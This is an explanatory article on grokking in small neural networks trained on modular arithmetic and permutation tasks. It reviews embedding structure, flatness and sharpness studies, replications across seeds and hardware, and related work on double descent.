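The network's output layer has a list of 128 numbers for each possible answer, much like the embeddings of the input symbols. The published plots show these lists as points, projected from 128 dimensions to two with t-SNE. This method is designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, but it preserves long distances much less faithfully, so the gaps between groups and the overall outline can mislead.

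In the plot for modular addition, Power and colleagues drew a line from each number to the number that is 8 greater. The lines form what they call a "number line", which closes into a circle. Modulo 97, it runs from 0 through 8 and 16 to 96, then continues at 7, because 96 + 8 is 104, which leaves remainder 7 when divided by 97. It passes through all 97 numbers before it returns to 0.

A circle with the numbers arranged in steps of 8 represents addition modulo 97 as well as one in steps of 1. Multiplying every number by 12 turns steps of 8 into steps of 96, which is the same as −1 modulo 97. This preserves sums, because 12a + 12b = 12(a + b). Since the symbols are arbitrary, the usual order has no advantage in this task.

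### Clusters of permutations

Each cluster in the S5 plot is a coset, which is the set obtained by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. Stander and colleagues give an example with the 24 ways to order four objects. Six of these leave object 4 in last place. Combining any two of the six also leaves it there, so the six form a subgroup. Swapping the first and last places in each of the six gives the six orderings with object 4 in first place, and these form a coset. The 24 orderings split into four cosets, one for each place object 4 can occupy.

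The subgroup in the OpenAI plot comes from two permutations of the objects 0 to 4. One swaps 0 with 3 and 1 with 4, and the other swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. Doing one after the other moves all five objects round in a single cycle, so together they generate ten permutations, which match the rotations and reflections of a regular pentagon. The 120 permutations therefore split into 12 cosets of ten. These correspond to the 12 ways to seat five people at a round table if all that matters is who sits next to whom. (Some clusters are cosets of the same subgroup with the objects relabelled.)

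The network could have found this grouping only from the training entries. Stander and colleagues later found units that respond to cosets in simpler networks trained on S5. Every network they trained had at least two units that tracked whether a permutation was even or odd, and other units tracked cosets of a subgroup with 20 members. A permutation's parity and its coset together place it in one of 12 groups of ten, which are the cosets of the pentagon subgroup. The OpenAI clusters may have a similar origin, but the networks differ enough that this is a guess.

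Power and colleagues found such structure in "some networks" but did not report how many they examined. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay. The selected plots show that a network can organize its symbols this way and suggest that it has learned something about the rule, but they don't show how often this happens or whether networks with untidy plots generalized less well.

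### One circle, two ways to add

Networks whose embeddings form a circle can still add in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of small transformer on addition modulo 59, and the embeddings of both usually formed circles. The kind with ordinary attention added the angles of the two numbers, as a clock hand moves three hours on from 10 to reach 1. The kind with attention fixed at a constant used the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, because all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle.

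The midpoint method cannot distinguish between sums when the two numbers being added are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the two methods apart. When they kept only one circle from the embeddings, the midpoint network's accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, while the other network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

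The midpoint network also had three extra circles that were easy to see in its embeddings but contributed little. On their own they gave 16.7% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for its three main circles. So a network may not rely on a pattern that is visible in its embeddings. Before this comparison, Nanda and colleagues had worked out the trigonometric algorithm behind the angle method in transformers trained on modular addition, and confirmed it by removing parts of the computation, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

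Researchers disagreed about which algorithm networks trained on S5 used, even after studying the weights closely. Stander and colleagues recreated an earlier team's set-up and reached a different conclusion.

### Embeddings during training

The OpenAI plots show only the end of training, so they don't show when the structure formed. Liu and colleagues followed the input embeddings of a transformer as it learned addition modulo 53. They plotted the embeddings along the top two principal components, the two directions in which the points spread out most. After 1,000 steps, training accuracy was 100% but validation accuracy was about 10%, and neither this plot nor t-SNE showed any structure. By step 20,000, validation accuracy was 100% and the numbers formed a circle.

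They also tracked the effective dimension of the embeddings, which does not depend on how the embeddings are plotted. It is the exponential of the entropy of the shares of variance in each direction, so it equals n if the points spread equally in n directions. Over 100 seeds, it rose until the networks generalized and then fell steeply. This is better evidence than one series of pictures, although a fall in dimension could reflect many kinds of structure besides a circle.

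Liu and colleagues warned that no projection is guaranteed to find structure. A 2026 rerun with the same modulus and a one-layer transformer, 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition*, illustrates this. In the top two principal components, the fully trained network looked the same as the untrained one, even though the trained network had 100% validation accuracy.

The rerun's network had four circles in its embeddings, each with a different frequency and each accounting for 19–26% of the variance. A circle's frequency is the number of times you go round it while counting through all the numbers, so the OpenAI circle, in steps of 8, has frequency 12. The top two components held only 29% of the variance and mixed all four circles into a blob, but each circle was almost perfect on a plane chosen for its frequency. Kitouni, who coauthored the original plot, had already noted in *Some thoughts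 on Grokking* that a circle can be spread over many components.

The rerun also showed that structure can build up while validation accuracy is still low, at least in a second network, trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. That network's validation accuracy passed 90% at epoch 10,017. 575-lab counted a circle as clean when more than 90% of the variation in its plane followed its frequency. One circle was clean by epoch 4,100, and the other three became clean between epochs 8,400 and 10,300. An earlier run with the same settings, seed and data split ended with five frequencies instead of four, which 575-lab attributes to rounding differences on the graphics processor.

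Liu and colleagues projected the initial embeddings onto the final axes and found that they already contained traces of the final structure. Kitouni suggests that the network picks a good arrangement at the start and prunes away the rest. But the final axes were chosen with hindsight, and 53 random points in 256 dimensions always form a circle when projected onto some plane. The question is why training ends up near such a plane.

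In *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026) tested for loops in the embeddings without choosing a plane. Their method links all points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually increases that distance. A ring of points becomes a loop when neighbouring points link up, and the loop lasts until links fill in the middle. For transformers learning addition modulo 197, the longest-lasting loop persisted over a range of distances of about 0.08 during memorization and 0.20–0.25 after generalization. The pattern held across three moduli, with five seeds for each setting. It disappeared when the researchers shuffled so many training answers that the networks failed to generalize.

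However, weaker structure can appear without generalization. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on half of the addition table modulo 97, but always put a + b and b + a on the same side of the split. Validation accuracy stayed low across ten seeds. A few frequencies still stood out in the weights, though much less than in networks that generalized. The networks with low accuracy might have generalized with more training steps, so the faint pattern may have been an early stage of slow learning. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) also reports structure in networks that did not generalize on modular addition and S5, but it looked different from the structure in networks that did.

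### Sharpness on S5

Sharpness measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Near a minimum, moving the weights a small distance δ in one direction raises the loss by about ½λδ², where λ is the curvature in that direction. If δ is 0.1, a curvature of 2 raises the loss by 0.01, while a curvature of 200 raises it by 1. A network with low curvature in every direction is in a flat region.

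Power and colleagues trained networks on the S5 task with different seeds for a fixed number of steps, chosen so that about half had reached high validation accuracy. They measured each network's sharpness by searching a small region around the final weights for the highest loss and comparing it with the loss at the weights themselves. Networks with lower sharpness tended to have higher validation accuracy. The Spearman correlation was −0.795, where −1 would mean that ranking the networks by sharpness exactly reverses their ranking by accuracy.

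The researchers do not report the number of networks, but the correlation and its significance level imply about 20. With that many networks, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak evidence that each reduction in sharpness goes with a gain in accuracy. If ten networks had generalized and ten had not, and all of the first ten were flatter than all of the others, the correlation would be about −0.75 even with no relation between sharpness and accuracy inside either group.

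Power and colleagues called the investigation preliminary and suggested that grokking may happen only after a network reaches a flatter region. This would fit their idea that noise in training steers networks towards such regions. But they measured one task at one moment, so the flatness could have come before, during or after generalization. Something else, such as the network's confidence, could also have produced both. Cross-entropy loss becomes flatter as the network's probabilities for the right training answers approach 1, even if none of its answers change.

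### Later tests of flatness

In *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025) measured flatness while training a two-layer transformer on half of a modular arithmetic table for a million steps, with three seeds. Their measure, relative flatness, combines the curvature at the output layer with the size of that layer's weights, and low values mean flat. It stayed high during memorization and fell sharply at about the time the networks began to generalize. The S5 result lacked this timing, but the timing alone doesn't show which change caused the other.

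Their claim that flatness is necessary rests on a different experiment, in which they rewarded networks trained on images and text for being sharp. On the image set CIFAR-10, validation accuracy stayed around 60% under this reward, compared with about 78% at best. It recovered after they removed the reward, though they also used standard regularization to help. The experiment shows that a strong push towards sharpness can hold back generalization on photographs, but they did not repeat it on operation tables.

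In the most direct test on operation tables, Harwani's *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) pushed in the opposite direction, using sharpness-aware minimization. At each step, this method looks for the weights with the highest loss within a set radius and lowers the loss there. The networks were transformers with one or two layers, trained on 30% of the examples for addition modulo 97 or 113. The table gives the results for one layer and modulus 113, with a radius of 0.5 for the runs that used sharpness-aware minimization. The last column is the average curvature in the steepest direction at the end of training.

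| Training method | Seeds that generalized | Mean validation accuracy | Steepest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regularization | 0 of 5 | 31% | 0.002 |
| Sharpness-aware only | 0 of 5 | 42% | 0.00003 |
| Weight decay only | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0.05 |
| Both | 5 of 5 | 100% | 1.3 |

Across all settings, none of the 180 runs with sharpness-aware training alone reached the 99% threshold, while 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did. Flatness was not enough to make these networks generalize in the time they had. They might have done so with more training, since other networks without weight decay have needed more than 500,000 steps. They also did more than memorize, since their average validation accuracy was between 28% and 45%. A network could score about 30% by copying answers from mirror-image examples, but Harwani describes a split by unordered pairs, which should prevent that.

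In the table, the networks that generalized are sharper than those that did not, the reverse of the S5 result. The two findings are compatible because Power and colleagues compared networks that differed in their seeds, whereas Harwani compared different training methods. Without weight decay, a network's outputs can keep growing more extreme, which flattens the region around the weights. Weight decay limits this growth, so it can leave a network sharper whether or not the network has learned the rule.

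Relative flatness has a similar problem, as Harwani points out. One factor in it is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. If the probability on the right answer rises from 0.9 to 0.999, this factor falls from about 0.19 to 0.002, even though the model's answer hasn't changed. The measure also ranked the training methods inconsistently. For modulus 113, one-layer networks with weight decay were flatter on average than unregularized ones (9 against 48), but two-layer networks with weight decay were far sharper (6.4 million against 12,300). Curvature in the steepest direction alone may also be a poor summary. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that measures based on curvature in all directions best captured how suddenly grokking happened in a three-layer network.

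A small mathematical example in Harwani shows why flatness might fail to separate memorization from a general rule. The task is to multiply the first two of many inputs, each of which is 1 or −1. One network memorizes, using a separate unit for every training example, and the other uses one unit for each of the four combinations of the first two inputs. In both networks, exactly one unit responds to each example, and with suitable weights it responds equally strongly. The two networks then have the same total curvature, but once the training set is large enough, the memorizing network needs more units and has larger weights overall, so weight decay penalizes it more. The example was built to have this property, so it does not show that transformers behave in the same way.

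Flatness did affect speed when weight decay was also present. For one-layer networks on addition modulo 97, the average time to generalize fell from 11,169 epochs with weight decay alone to 2,798 with weight decay and sharpness-aware training at the best radius. In *A Hessian View of Grokking in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues likewise combined strong weight decay with random noise in the weights, which penalizes curvature, and report a speed-up of at least 50% on seven arithmetic tasks. However, sharpness-aware training needs two gradient calculations per step instead of one, so a fourfold reduction in epochs is only about a twofold reduction in computation. For Harwani's two-layer networks, the best reductions in epochs were 1.6-fold and twofold, so computation did not fall.

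## Independent replications and what they changed

Programmers outside OpenAI were rebuilding the experiment within months of the workshop paper. From 2022, researchers repeated it with simpler networks. Late generalization appeared repeatedly, but the number of steps it took varied greatly.

### Code written from the paper

Charlie Snell's re-implementation is the earliest with a known date, and it includes a command to "roughly re-create" the published division graph. Snell created the repository on 17 November 2021, according to RepositoryStats' *Sea-Snell / grokking*, about seven weeks before the preprint came out.

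Teddy Koker's *Simple PyTorch Implementation of "Grokking"* also tried to reproduce the division graph. The code is undated, but it cites only the 2021 workshop paper. Koker called the default settings a "best (yet) attempt" and found the results "highly sensitive to optimizer hyperparameter selection", such as the choice of learning rate. That fits OpenAI's finding that networks trained on S5 generalized only at learning rates within a tenfold range.

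In another undated repository, Bendegúz Tóth trained a model on 30% of the division table and saw it generalize after about 10,000 steps. The published run took about ten times as long with 50% of the table. Tóth suspected that small differences in settings explained the gap, and the most likely one is weight decay. Tóth used the preprint's general list of settings, which includes a weight decay of 1, but OpenAI had turned weight decay off for the published run.

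Tóth also thought that networks generalized on S5 about ten times faster than published. This comparison is weaker because it relies on a graph of the accuracy networks reached within 100,000 steps, where a network that generalizes after 10,000 steps looks the same as one that needs all 100,000.

In March 2023 the blogger domluna rebuilt the transformer in the programming language Julia and tried four of the operations. The network generalized late but fairly quickly on addition, and took much longer on subtraction. It was so slow on the mixed rule of division and subtraction that domluna stopped the run at about 95% validation accuracy. It failed on x³ + xy² + y even when trained on 95% of the table, as OpenAI's network had. The subtraction result is hard to compare with OpenAI's. Domluna allowed negative answers, so the table seems to have been ordinary subtraction, which has almost twice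 as many possible answers as subtraction modulo 97.

### Raising the learning rate partway

More runs appeared in a discussion on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, under a post of 8 February 2022 by Pope (2022), *Hypothesis*. Rohin Shah, one of the commenters, wondered whether a network that had begun to generalize would finish 100 times sooner if its learning rate were 100 times higher. Tom Lieberum and Quintin Pope tried smaller increases:

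| Experimenter | Operation | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum | addition | 10 times higher from step 300 | finished by about step 450 instead of 2,000 |
| Lieberum | S5 | various increases | never helped |
| Lieberum | division | 5 times higher partway | lost the progress already made |
| Lieberum | division | 5 times higher from the start | worked very well |
| Pope | not named | 10 times higher after step 1,000 | did not finish |
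| Pope | not named | 50 times higher after step 1,000 | finished sooner |

Lieberum's success with addition is weaker evidence than it looks. The network reached 100% training accuracy only at step 500, so the increase at step 300 came before it had finished memorizing. Shah also noticed that when the network had fitted the training data, its validation accuracy was already close to 50%, about what it would score if it had learned only that the order of the operands doesn't matter. Lieberum then switched to S5, where order does matter, and the benefit disappeared.

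The timing also differed from OpenAI's. Lieberum's S5 network fitted its training data in about 1,500 steps, and its validation accuracy then took between 1,000 and 2,500 steps to rise, depending on where one starts counting. Lieberum used his own code, which he said behaved slightly differently. Neither he nor Pope reported how many seeds they used, so some of the contradictions in the table may be due to chance.

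### Four outcomes from the same table

Liu and colleagues made the first systematic map of when the delay appears. They trained a transformer on addition modulo 53, without a token for the operation. When they used the same settings for the whole network, it generalized late. They then fixed the learning rate of the embeddings at 0.001 and varied the learning rate and weight decay of the rest of the network. The combinations produced four outcomes:

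| Outcome | Fits the training entries? | Gets held-out entries right? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | yes | yes, promptly |
| Grokking | yes | yes, but late |
| Memorization | yes | no |
| Confusion | no | no |

Comprehension was the important addition because it showed that the delay is avoidable: the same network could learn the same addition table without one. With enough dropout, the transformer also generalized without the delay, in under 1,000 steps.

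Liu and colleagues also saw the four outcomes in their simpler network, which adds the positions of the two inputs and has no attention. In most of these grids, grokking lay between comprehension and memorization. They took this to suggest that grokking comes from badly tuned settings. This describes their grids reasonably well, but a network they classed as memorizing might have generalized later.

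Shabalin, Sadrtdinov and Shabalin published a formal reproduction of this work in 2023, as part of a challenge in which researchers repeat published machine-learning experiments. Tian and colleagues cite it for late generalization on images of handwritten digits, which the experimenters produced by using only 1,000 training images and making the initial weights nine times larger.

Tian and colleagues also made their own grids, for powers (x to the power y) instead of sums. They counted a run as grokking if held-out accuracy was below 50% when training accuracy first reached 95%, and both were at least 95% at the end. With answers modulo 1997, no combination of settings produced grokking at any table size they tried. As the table grew, memorization gradually disappeared and comprehension became more common. With answers modulo 997, grokking appeared at intermediate table sizes. So which settings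 produce a delay, if any, depends on the task and the amount of data.

### How much of the original network is necessary

In 2022 Lieberum and Neel Nanda published a detailed analysis of a one-layer transformer they had trained on 30% of the addition table modulo 113, with a weight decay of 1. This analysis was the forerunner of *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network still generalized late, and having only one layer made it much easier to analyze.

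Gromov simplified the network much further in 2023, to two layers of weights with no attention. Yuxi Liu's *Grokking Modular Arithmetics* (2023) reproduces this network and describes its design. Each hidden unit squares its input, there are no constant terms, and the loss is the squared error. When the training set included enough of the table, Gromov's networks generalized late even under plain gradient descent without regularization.

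Together with later studies, these experiments rule out most parts of the original recipe as requirements:

| Part of the original recipe | Late generalization without it |
|---|---|
| Second transformer layer | Nanda and Lieberum |
| Attention | Gromov; Liu and colleagues' simpler network |
| Token for the operation | Liu and colleagues |
| Adam or AdamW | Gromov |
| Random minibatches | Tian and colleagues |
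| Cross-entropy loss | Gromov |
| Weight decay | Gromov; Tian and colleagues |

This does not make the parts irrelevant, as the effect of weight decay on the delay shows.

Another proposed explanation for grokking was the slingshot, a sudden spike in training loss. In *The Slingshot Mechanism* (2022), Thilak and colleagues reported that grokking happened almost exclusively near the onset of slingshots and that runs without them did not grok. Gromov's results under plain gradient descent show that this is not true of every network. Slingshots are also not sufficient for grokking. Tian and colleagues found slingshots without grokking in their own experiments on addition, and noted that Thilak and colleagues had seen this too. When Tian and colleagues changed only how they split the addition table into training and validation sets, the spikes in training loss continued but validation accuracy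 stayed low.

### Success as a share of seeds

Most of these replications cover only a few runs. In July 2026, Ootani instead measured how often networks generalize, using at least ten seeds for most comparisons. This was practical because the network, a published language model called Glimmer-1-Base, is a two-layer transformer with a width of 16 and only 11,856 parameters. Its makers had trained it on a small amount of text, and Ootani trained it further on arithmetic with the digits 0 to 9. A run counted as a success if its validation accuracy reached 70% at any point.

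For addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 table entries in training, the success rate rose with weight decay and then collapsed:

| Weight decay | Seeds that succeeded | Mean best validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 42% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 82% |
| 1 | 0% | 2% |

Ootani reports ten seeds per setting, but the setting with a 27% result must have had more, since ten seeds can't produce that figure. The difference between 20% and 27% is well within the range of chance, unlike the rise to 90% and the collapse to zero. Ootani expected this pattern based on *Omnigrok*. But the best setting differs from OpenAI's, and the decay of 1 that worked so well in the original experiments stopped this network from learning at all.

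The 70% threshold is low for addition. With 80% of the table in training, a network could score about 75% on the other 20 entries by copying the answer for b + a when asked for a + b, so some of the networks counted as successes may not have learned to add. Ootani repeated the count with a threshold of 80%, and the rates became 20%, 17%, 70% and 0%. The pattern is the same, but a network that copies could still pass by luck, since one more correct entry would raise its score from 75% to 80%.

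The study also focuses more on whether networks generalize than on whether they do so late. In the addition runs with a decay of 0.1, validation accuracy rose sharply somewhere between epochs 320 and 760. Training accuracy had risen only shortly before, so these runs barely meet the usual definition of grokking.

### A data threshold that depends on the number of answers

Ootani also varied the amount of training data on harder tasks with four inputs, which have 10,000 possible questions. Each cell gives the number of successful seeds:

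| Task | 5% of questions | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + cd modulo 7 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd modulo 9 | not tried | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd modulo 10 | not tried | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)(c + d) modulo 10 | not tried | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The original experiment used only three to five seeds, but a follow-up with ten supports the pattern. With 2,000 training questions, all ten networks learned each formula modulo 8, but only four of the ten learned ab + cd modulo 10, and only three learned (a + b)(c + d). The number of possible answers therefore mattered much more than the formula. With 3,000 questions, at least nine of the ten networks succeeded in every case.

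Gromov had found the opposite trend, with the critical fraction falling as the modulus grew. The two results are compatible. In the usual experiments, a larger modulus means a larger table, so the same fraction contains many more examples. Ootani's inputs were always single digits, so a larger modulus increased the number of possible answers without increasing the number of possible inputs.

The trend is unreliable close to the threshold. On a task with three inputs and 30% of the questions used for training, none of ten seeds succeeded modulo 5, while all ten succeeded modulo 6. Ootani suggests that moduli that divide ten behave differently because the inputs are the ten digits.

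Splitting a hard task into easy ones can get around the threshold. With 160 examples of ab + cd modulo 10, no network succeeded. Ootani then divided the same number of examples between two networks, one for multiplication and one for addition, and chained them together. All ten seeds succeeded at a weight decay of 0.1. A single network that also learned to write out the intermediate results still failed with every seed, so training on those results doesn't explain the improvement. The likelier explanation is that 80 examples cover most of a 100-entry table, while 160 cover only 1.6% of the 10,000 questions, so much of the chained networks' success was memorization.

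### Processors and thread counts

Two runs with the same seed can still end differently. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds that up to 101. Dividing the work among several processor threads can change the order of addition.

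Ootani trained networks on addition modulo 10 with 300 seeds, once on a single thread and once on four. Both runs of each seed used the same initial weights, data and batch order. The number of successes only rose from 74 to 81, but 49 outcomes changed, with 21 seeds succeeding only on one thread and 28 only on four. One seed's best accuracy went from 25% to 100%.

Switching from a CPU to a GPU had a similar effect. Of 100 seeds, 86 succeeded on the CPU and 85 on the GPU, but 19 had different outcomes on the two. Nine of the 14 seeds that failed on the CPU must therefore have succeeded on the GPU, so whether a seed fails depends partly on the hardware.

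Both tests used a very small network with settings at which some seeds succeed and others fail. Ootani does not claim that larger networks are equally sensitive, but two of 575-lab's runs from the same seed differed, which suggests that rounding can affect larger networks too.

Ootani had nearly reported three effects that later disappeared:

- The network seemed unable to learn ab + cd modulo 10. It had seen only about 8% of the questions, and it learned the task when given 40%.
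- Using a different number of threads seemed to lower the score from 95% to 55%. Over many seeds there was no overall difference.
- A graphics processor seemed to hold the score down to 45%, compared with 95% on an ordinary processor. Again, the difference vanished over many seeds.

Ootani attributes all three to the choice of seed, but this does not fit the first. All ten seeds had failed at 8%, so more seeds would have given the same result. Only more training data overturned that conclusion.

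### Transformers against simpler networks

In March 2026, Manir and Rupa's *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* compared types of neural network on addition modulo 97, using 20% of the addition table for training. Their baseline was a feed-forward network with two hidden layers, trained by gradient descent with momentum. In the run they show, training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000 and validation accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000.

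They describe the validation accuracy on the plateau, about 19.9%, as near chance, although guessing would give 1%. The network adds the embeddings of its two inputs, so it cannot distinguish a + b from b + a. It would therefore reach about 20% just by correctly answering validation pairs whose mirror images were in the training set, so the plateau is consistent with pure memorization.

The delay varies so much between seeds of the same network that a single run gives little information about it. Three more seeds had delays of 20,000, 26,000 and 210,000 steps, and a fifth seed had not generalized after 400,000 steps. Manir and Rupa leave such failures out of their averages, which makes the average delay look shorter than it is.

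Their estimate of the difference between transformers and feed-forward networks changed twice. In an early comparison, the transformer took 2.18 times as long as the feed-forward network. With revised settings the ratio was 1.11, and they conclude in the paper's abstract that the gap "largely disappears". A last comparison, using the weight decay they judged best for each network, gave a ratio of 1.90, which they call definitive.

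| Comparison (five seeds each) | Mean delay, feed-forward | Mean delay, transformer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised settings | 45,600 | 50,800 | 1.11 |
| Best weight decay for each | 26,800 | 50,800 | 1.90 |

The ratio changed because the feed-forward network became faster. Manir and Rupa instead attribute the change to the transformer's weight decay, which they say was too low in the earlier comparison, but raising it from 1 to 5 left the transformer's mean delay unchanged. They had picked 5 because it gave a mean delay of 24,000 steps over three seeds, an advantage that disappeared with five seeds. The transformer's delays also varied widely, so neither ratio is precise.

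The paper's claim about depth has a similar weakness. Four-layer feed-forward networks failed to generalize with all five seeds, and Manir and Rupa conclude that deeper networks need extra features to stabilize training. But the feed-forward network in the comparison above also had four layers, and it generalized with every seed without those features. It was wider and used a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay. The failed networks did not fit their training data, so their settings are a better explanation than their depth.

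The results on weight decay are more convincing. In the four-layer feed-forward network, the mean delay was 220,000 steps at a decay of 0.0001, about 45,000 at 0.0005 and about 25,000 at 0.001. The delay was roughly inversely proportional to weight decay, as other researchers had found in transformers trained with a different optimizer. At 0.002 the network could no longer fit its training data. The transformer worked best at much higher weight decay. It did not generalize within 400,000 steps at 0.01, and took about 203,000 steps at 0.1. Between 0.5 and 5, the delays were much shorter but showed no clear trend.

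### The original set-up again

In October 2026 Tian and colleagues trained a network very similar to OpenAI's, with two layers, a width of 128, four attention heads, 10% dropout and no weight decay. They used the whole training set in every batch and gradually lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. They describe their task, addition modulo 97, as the original one, but OpenAI's published curve was for division.

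When trained on half the table, the network reached 100% training accuracy at around epoch 1,000 but generalized much later. In between, its training loss fell from about 0.002 to 0.0002. This confirms, in a network much like the original, that training can keep changing the weights long after the network gets every training example right.

The dependence on data also replicated. The network generalized late when trained on 45% of the table, but did not fully generalize within 150,000 epochs when trained on 40%. That limit may have been too short, because some seeds needed more than 500,000 steps in the May 2026 rerun of OpenAI's code, which also used 40% of the table and no weight decay.

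How the researchers split the table mattered as much as how much of it they used. Tian and colleagues' networks had failed to generalize when each mirror-image pair was kept together on one side of the split. Late generalization returned when the researchers divided 40% of the pairs between the two sides, but not when they divided 30%.

They explain this by counting different sums, with 3 + 8 and 8 + 3 counted as one. With an ordinary random split, the network failed when its training set covered 64% of the different sums and succeeded at 70%. With the controlled splits, it failed at 65% and succeeded at 68%. The close match suggests that, for addition, the number of different sums measures the data better than the number of table entries.

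Tian and colleagues call the failure under the fully mirrored split "anti-grokking" and describe it as stable. It probably depends on the lack of weight decay, because nearly all of Harwani's networks with weight decay generalized despite a similar split.

### Why the step counts did not carry over

The replications agree that networks can generalize long after they have fitted the training data, and that more data and moderately strong weight decay bring this forward. They do not agree on how long it takes, even for addition:

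| Source | Network | Modulus | Training fraction | Epochs to fit the training data | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 575-lab | one-layer transformer | 53 | 50% | 93 | 1,637 |
| 575-lab | one-layer transformer | 113 | 30% | 136 | 10,017 |
| Manir and Rupa | feed-forward, two hidden layers | 97 | 20% | 1,000 | 33,000 |
| Manir and Rupa | one-layer transformer, decay of 1 | 97 | 20% | 2,000 to 4,000 | 32,000 to 80,000 |

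575-lab counts a network as generalizing once it reaches 90% validation accuracy, while Manir and Rupa use 99%. In these runs, generalization took between nine and 74 times as long as fitting the training data. The ratio was much smaller in a run on addition modulo 113 in *ExPLAIND* (2025), where training accuracy was nearly perfect at around step 800 and validation accuracy reached 100% at step 1,939.

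None of these comes close to the factor of 1,000 in the original paper. The nearest is the May 2026 rerun without weight decay, which used OpenAI's own code. A very long delay therefore seems reproducible, but only under conditions close to those OpenAI chose to show one. The factor of 1,000 applies to those conditions and is not typical of grokking.

### Checking a claimed replication

These studies suggest several checks for anyone reading a new claim to have reproduced grokking:

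- Look for the step at which each accuracy curve passes a stated threshold. If validation accuracy follows training accuracy closely, the network has generalized but has not grokked.
- Work out what a network could score by memorizing and copying mirror images. For addition, validation accuracy should be well above the training fraction before it counts as evidence of the rule.
- Compare the weight decay, optimizer, batch size, training fraction and step limit with those of the run that the experiment is meant to reproduce. Tóth's tenfold difference probably came from weight decay alone.
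- Count the failed seeds. An average over successful seeds is misleading without the number that failed and the step at which training stopped.
- When a study compares two conditions, check that it used the same seeds, and preferably the same type of processor and number of threads, for both.
- Prefer measures that the researchers tested on new runs. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), the researchers defined a measure of timing on 15 seeds and then trained transformers with 15 new seeds to test it.
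- Ask whether the control experiment could have exposed a mistake. In *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026), the researchers reordered the units of trained networks in order to compare them, which should leave a network's answers unchanged. Their original control checked only that they could undo the reordering. It missed an error that changed the answers.

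## Why the result surprised researchers

By 2021, researchers knew that a neural network could memorize its training data and still do well on held-out data, and that its held-out results could get worse during training and then recover. They did not expect a network to stay near chance on held-out data for about 99,000 steps after fitting its training data and then become almost perfect. Power and colleagues write that practitioners were used to seeing only small improvements in validation accuracy once validation loss had stopped falling.

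### Memorizing and generalizing at the same time

In classical statistics, a model with too few parameters misses real patterns, while one with too many also fits noise in the training data. As models grow, their error on new data should therefore fall and then rise, in a U shape. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly".

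Neural networks had already broken this rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained an image-recognition network called Inception on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten categories. Their version of the network had about 1.65 million parameters, or 33 per photograph. They also trained it with random labels, so that a photograph of a cat might be labeled a truck.

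| Training labels | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | yes | 100% | 86.0% |
| correct | no | 100% | 85.8% |
| random | no | 100% | 9.8% |

The network could memorize 50,000 random labels, yet it generalized well when the labels were real. Weight decay made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers still didn't know what makes networks generalize in 2021, when Zhang and colleagues republished the paper with "(Still)" added to its title.

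Between steps 1,000 and 100,000, the division network's results looked like the bottom row of this table, with near-perfect training accuracy and held-out accuracy near chance, even though the answers it was trained on were all correct. Someone who knew the 2016 result could reasonably have concluded that the network was treating the division table as random and that more training would not help.

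### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues extended the U-shaped curve to larger models and found that error fell a second time, which they called double descent. In one experiment, they fitted 10,000 images of handwritten digits with models that used different numbers of random features, which are fixed random functions of the image. As the number of features grew, error on new images fell, then rose to a peak at 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit the training data and was useless on new images. With more features, error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum.

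At the peak, only one combination of the features fits the training data, even if it swings wildly between the data points. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and the researchers' method picks the fit with the smallest coefficients, which tends to be smoother. When they fitted ten points on a graph, their measure of coefficient size fell from about 695 with 40 random features to about 159 with 4,000.

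In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed that a single network's error on held-out data can fall, rise and then fall again during training. They saw this in large image networks trained on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs, with 20% of the training labels wrong. The error rose as the networks came close to fitting every training label. They wrote that "training longer can correct overfitting" about 17 months before the grokking paper appeared at its workshop. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, was at OpenAI.

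The second descent depends on which of the many possible fits the training method tends to find. In a blog version of the paper, *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, the team showed a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passed through noisy points from a cubic curve and stayed close to that curve. A reader replied that rescaling the polynomial's basis functions made it overfit badly. The researchers tried this and agreed, although they described the new fit as fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes.

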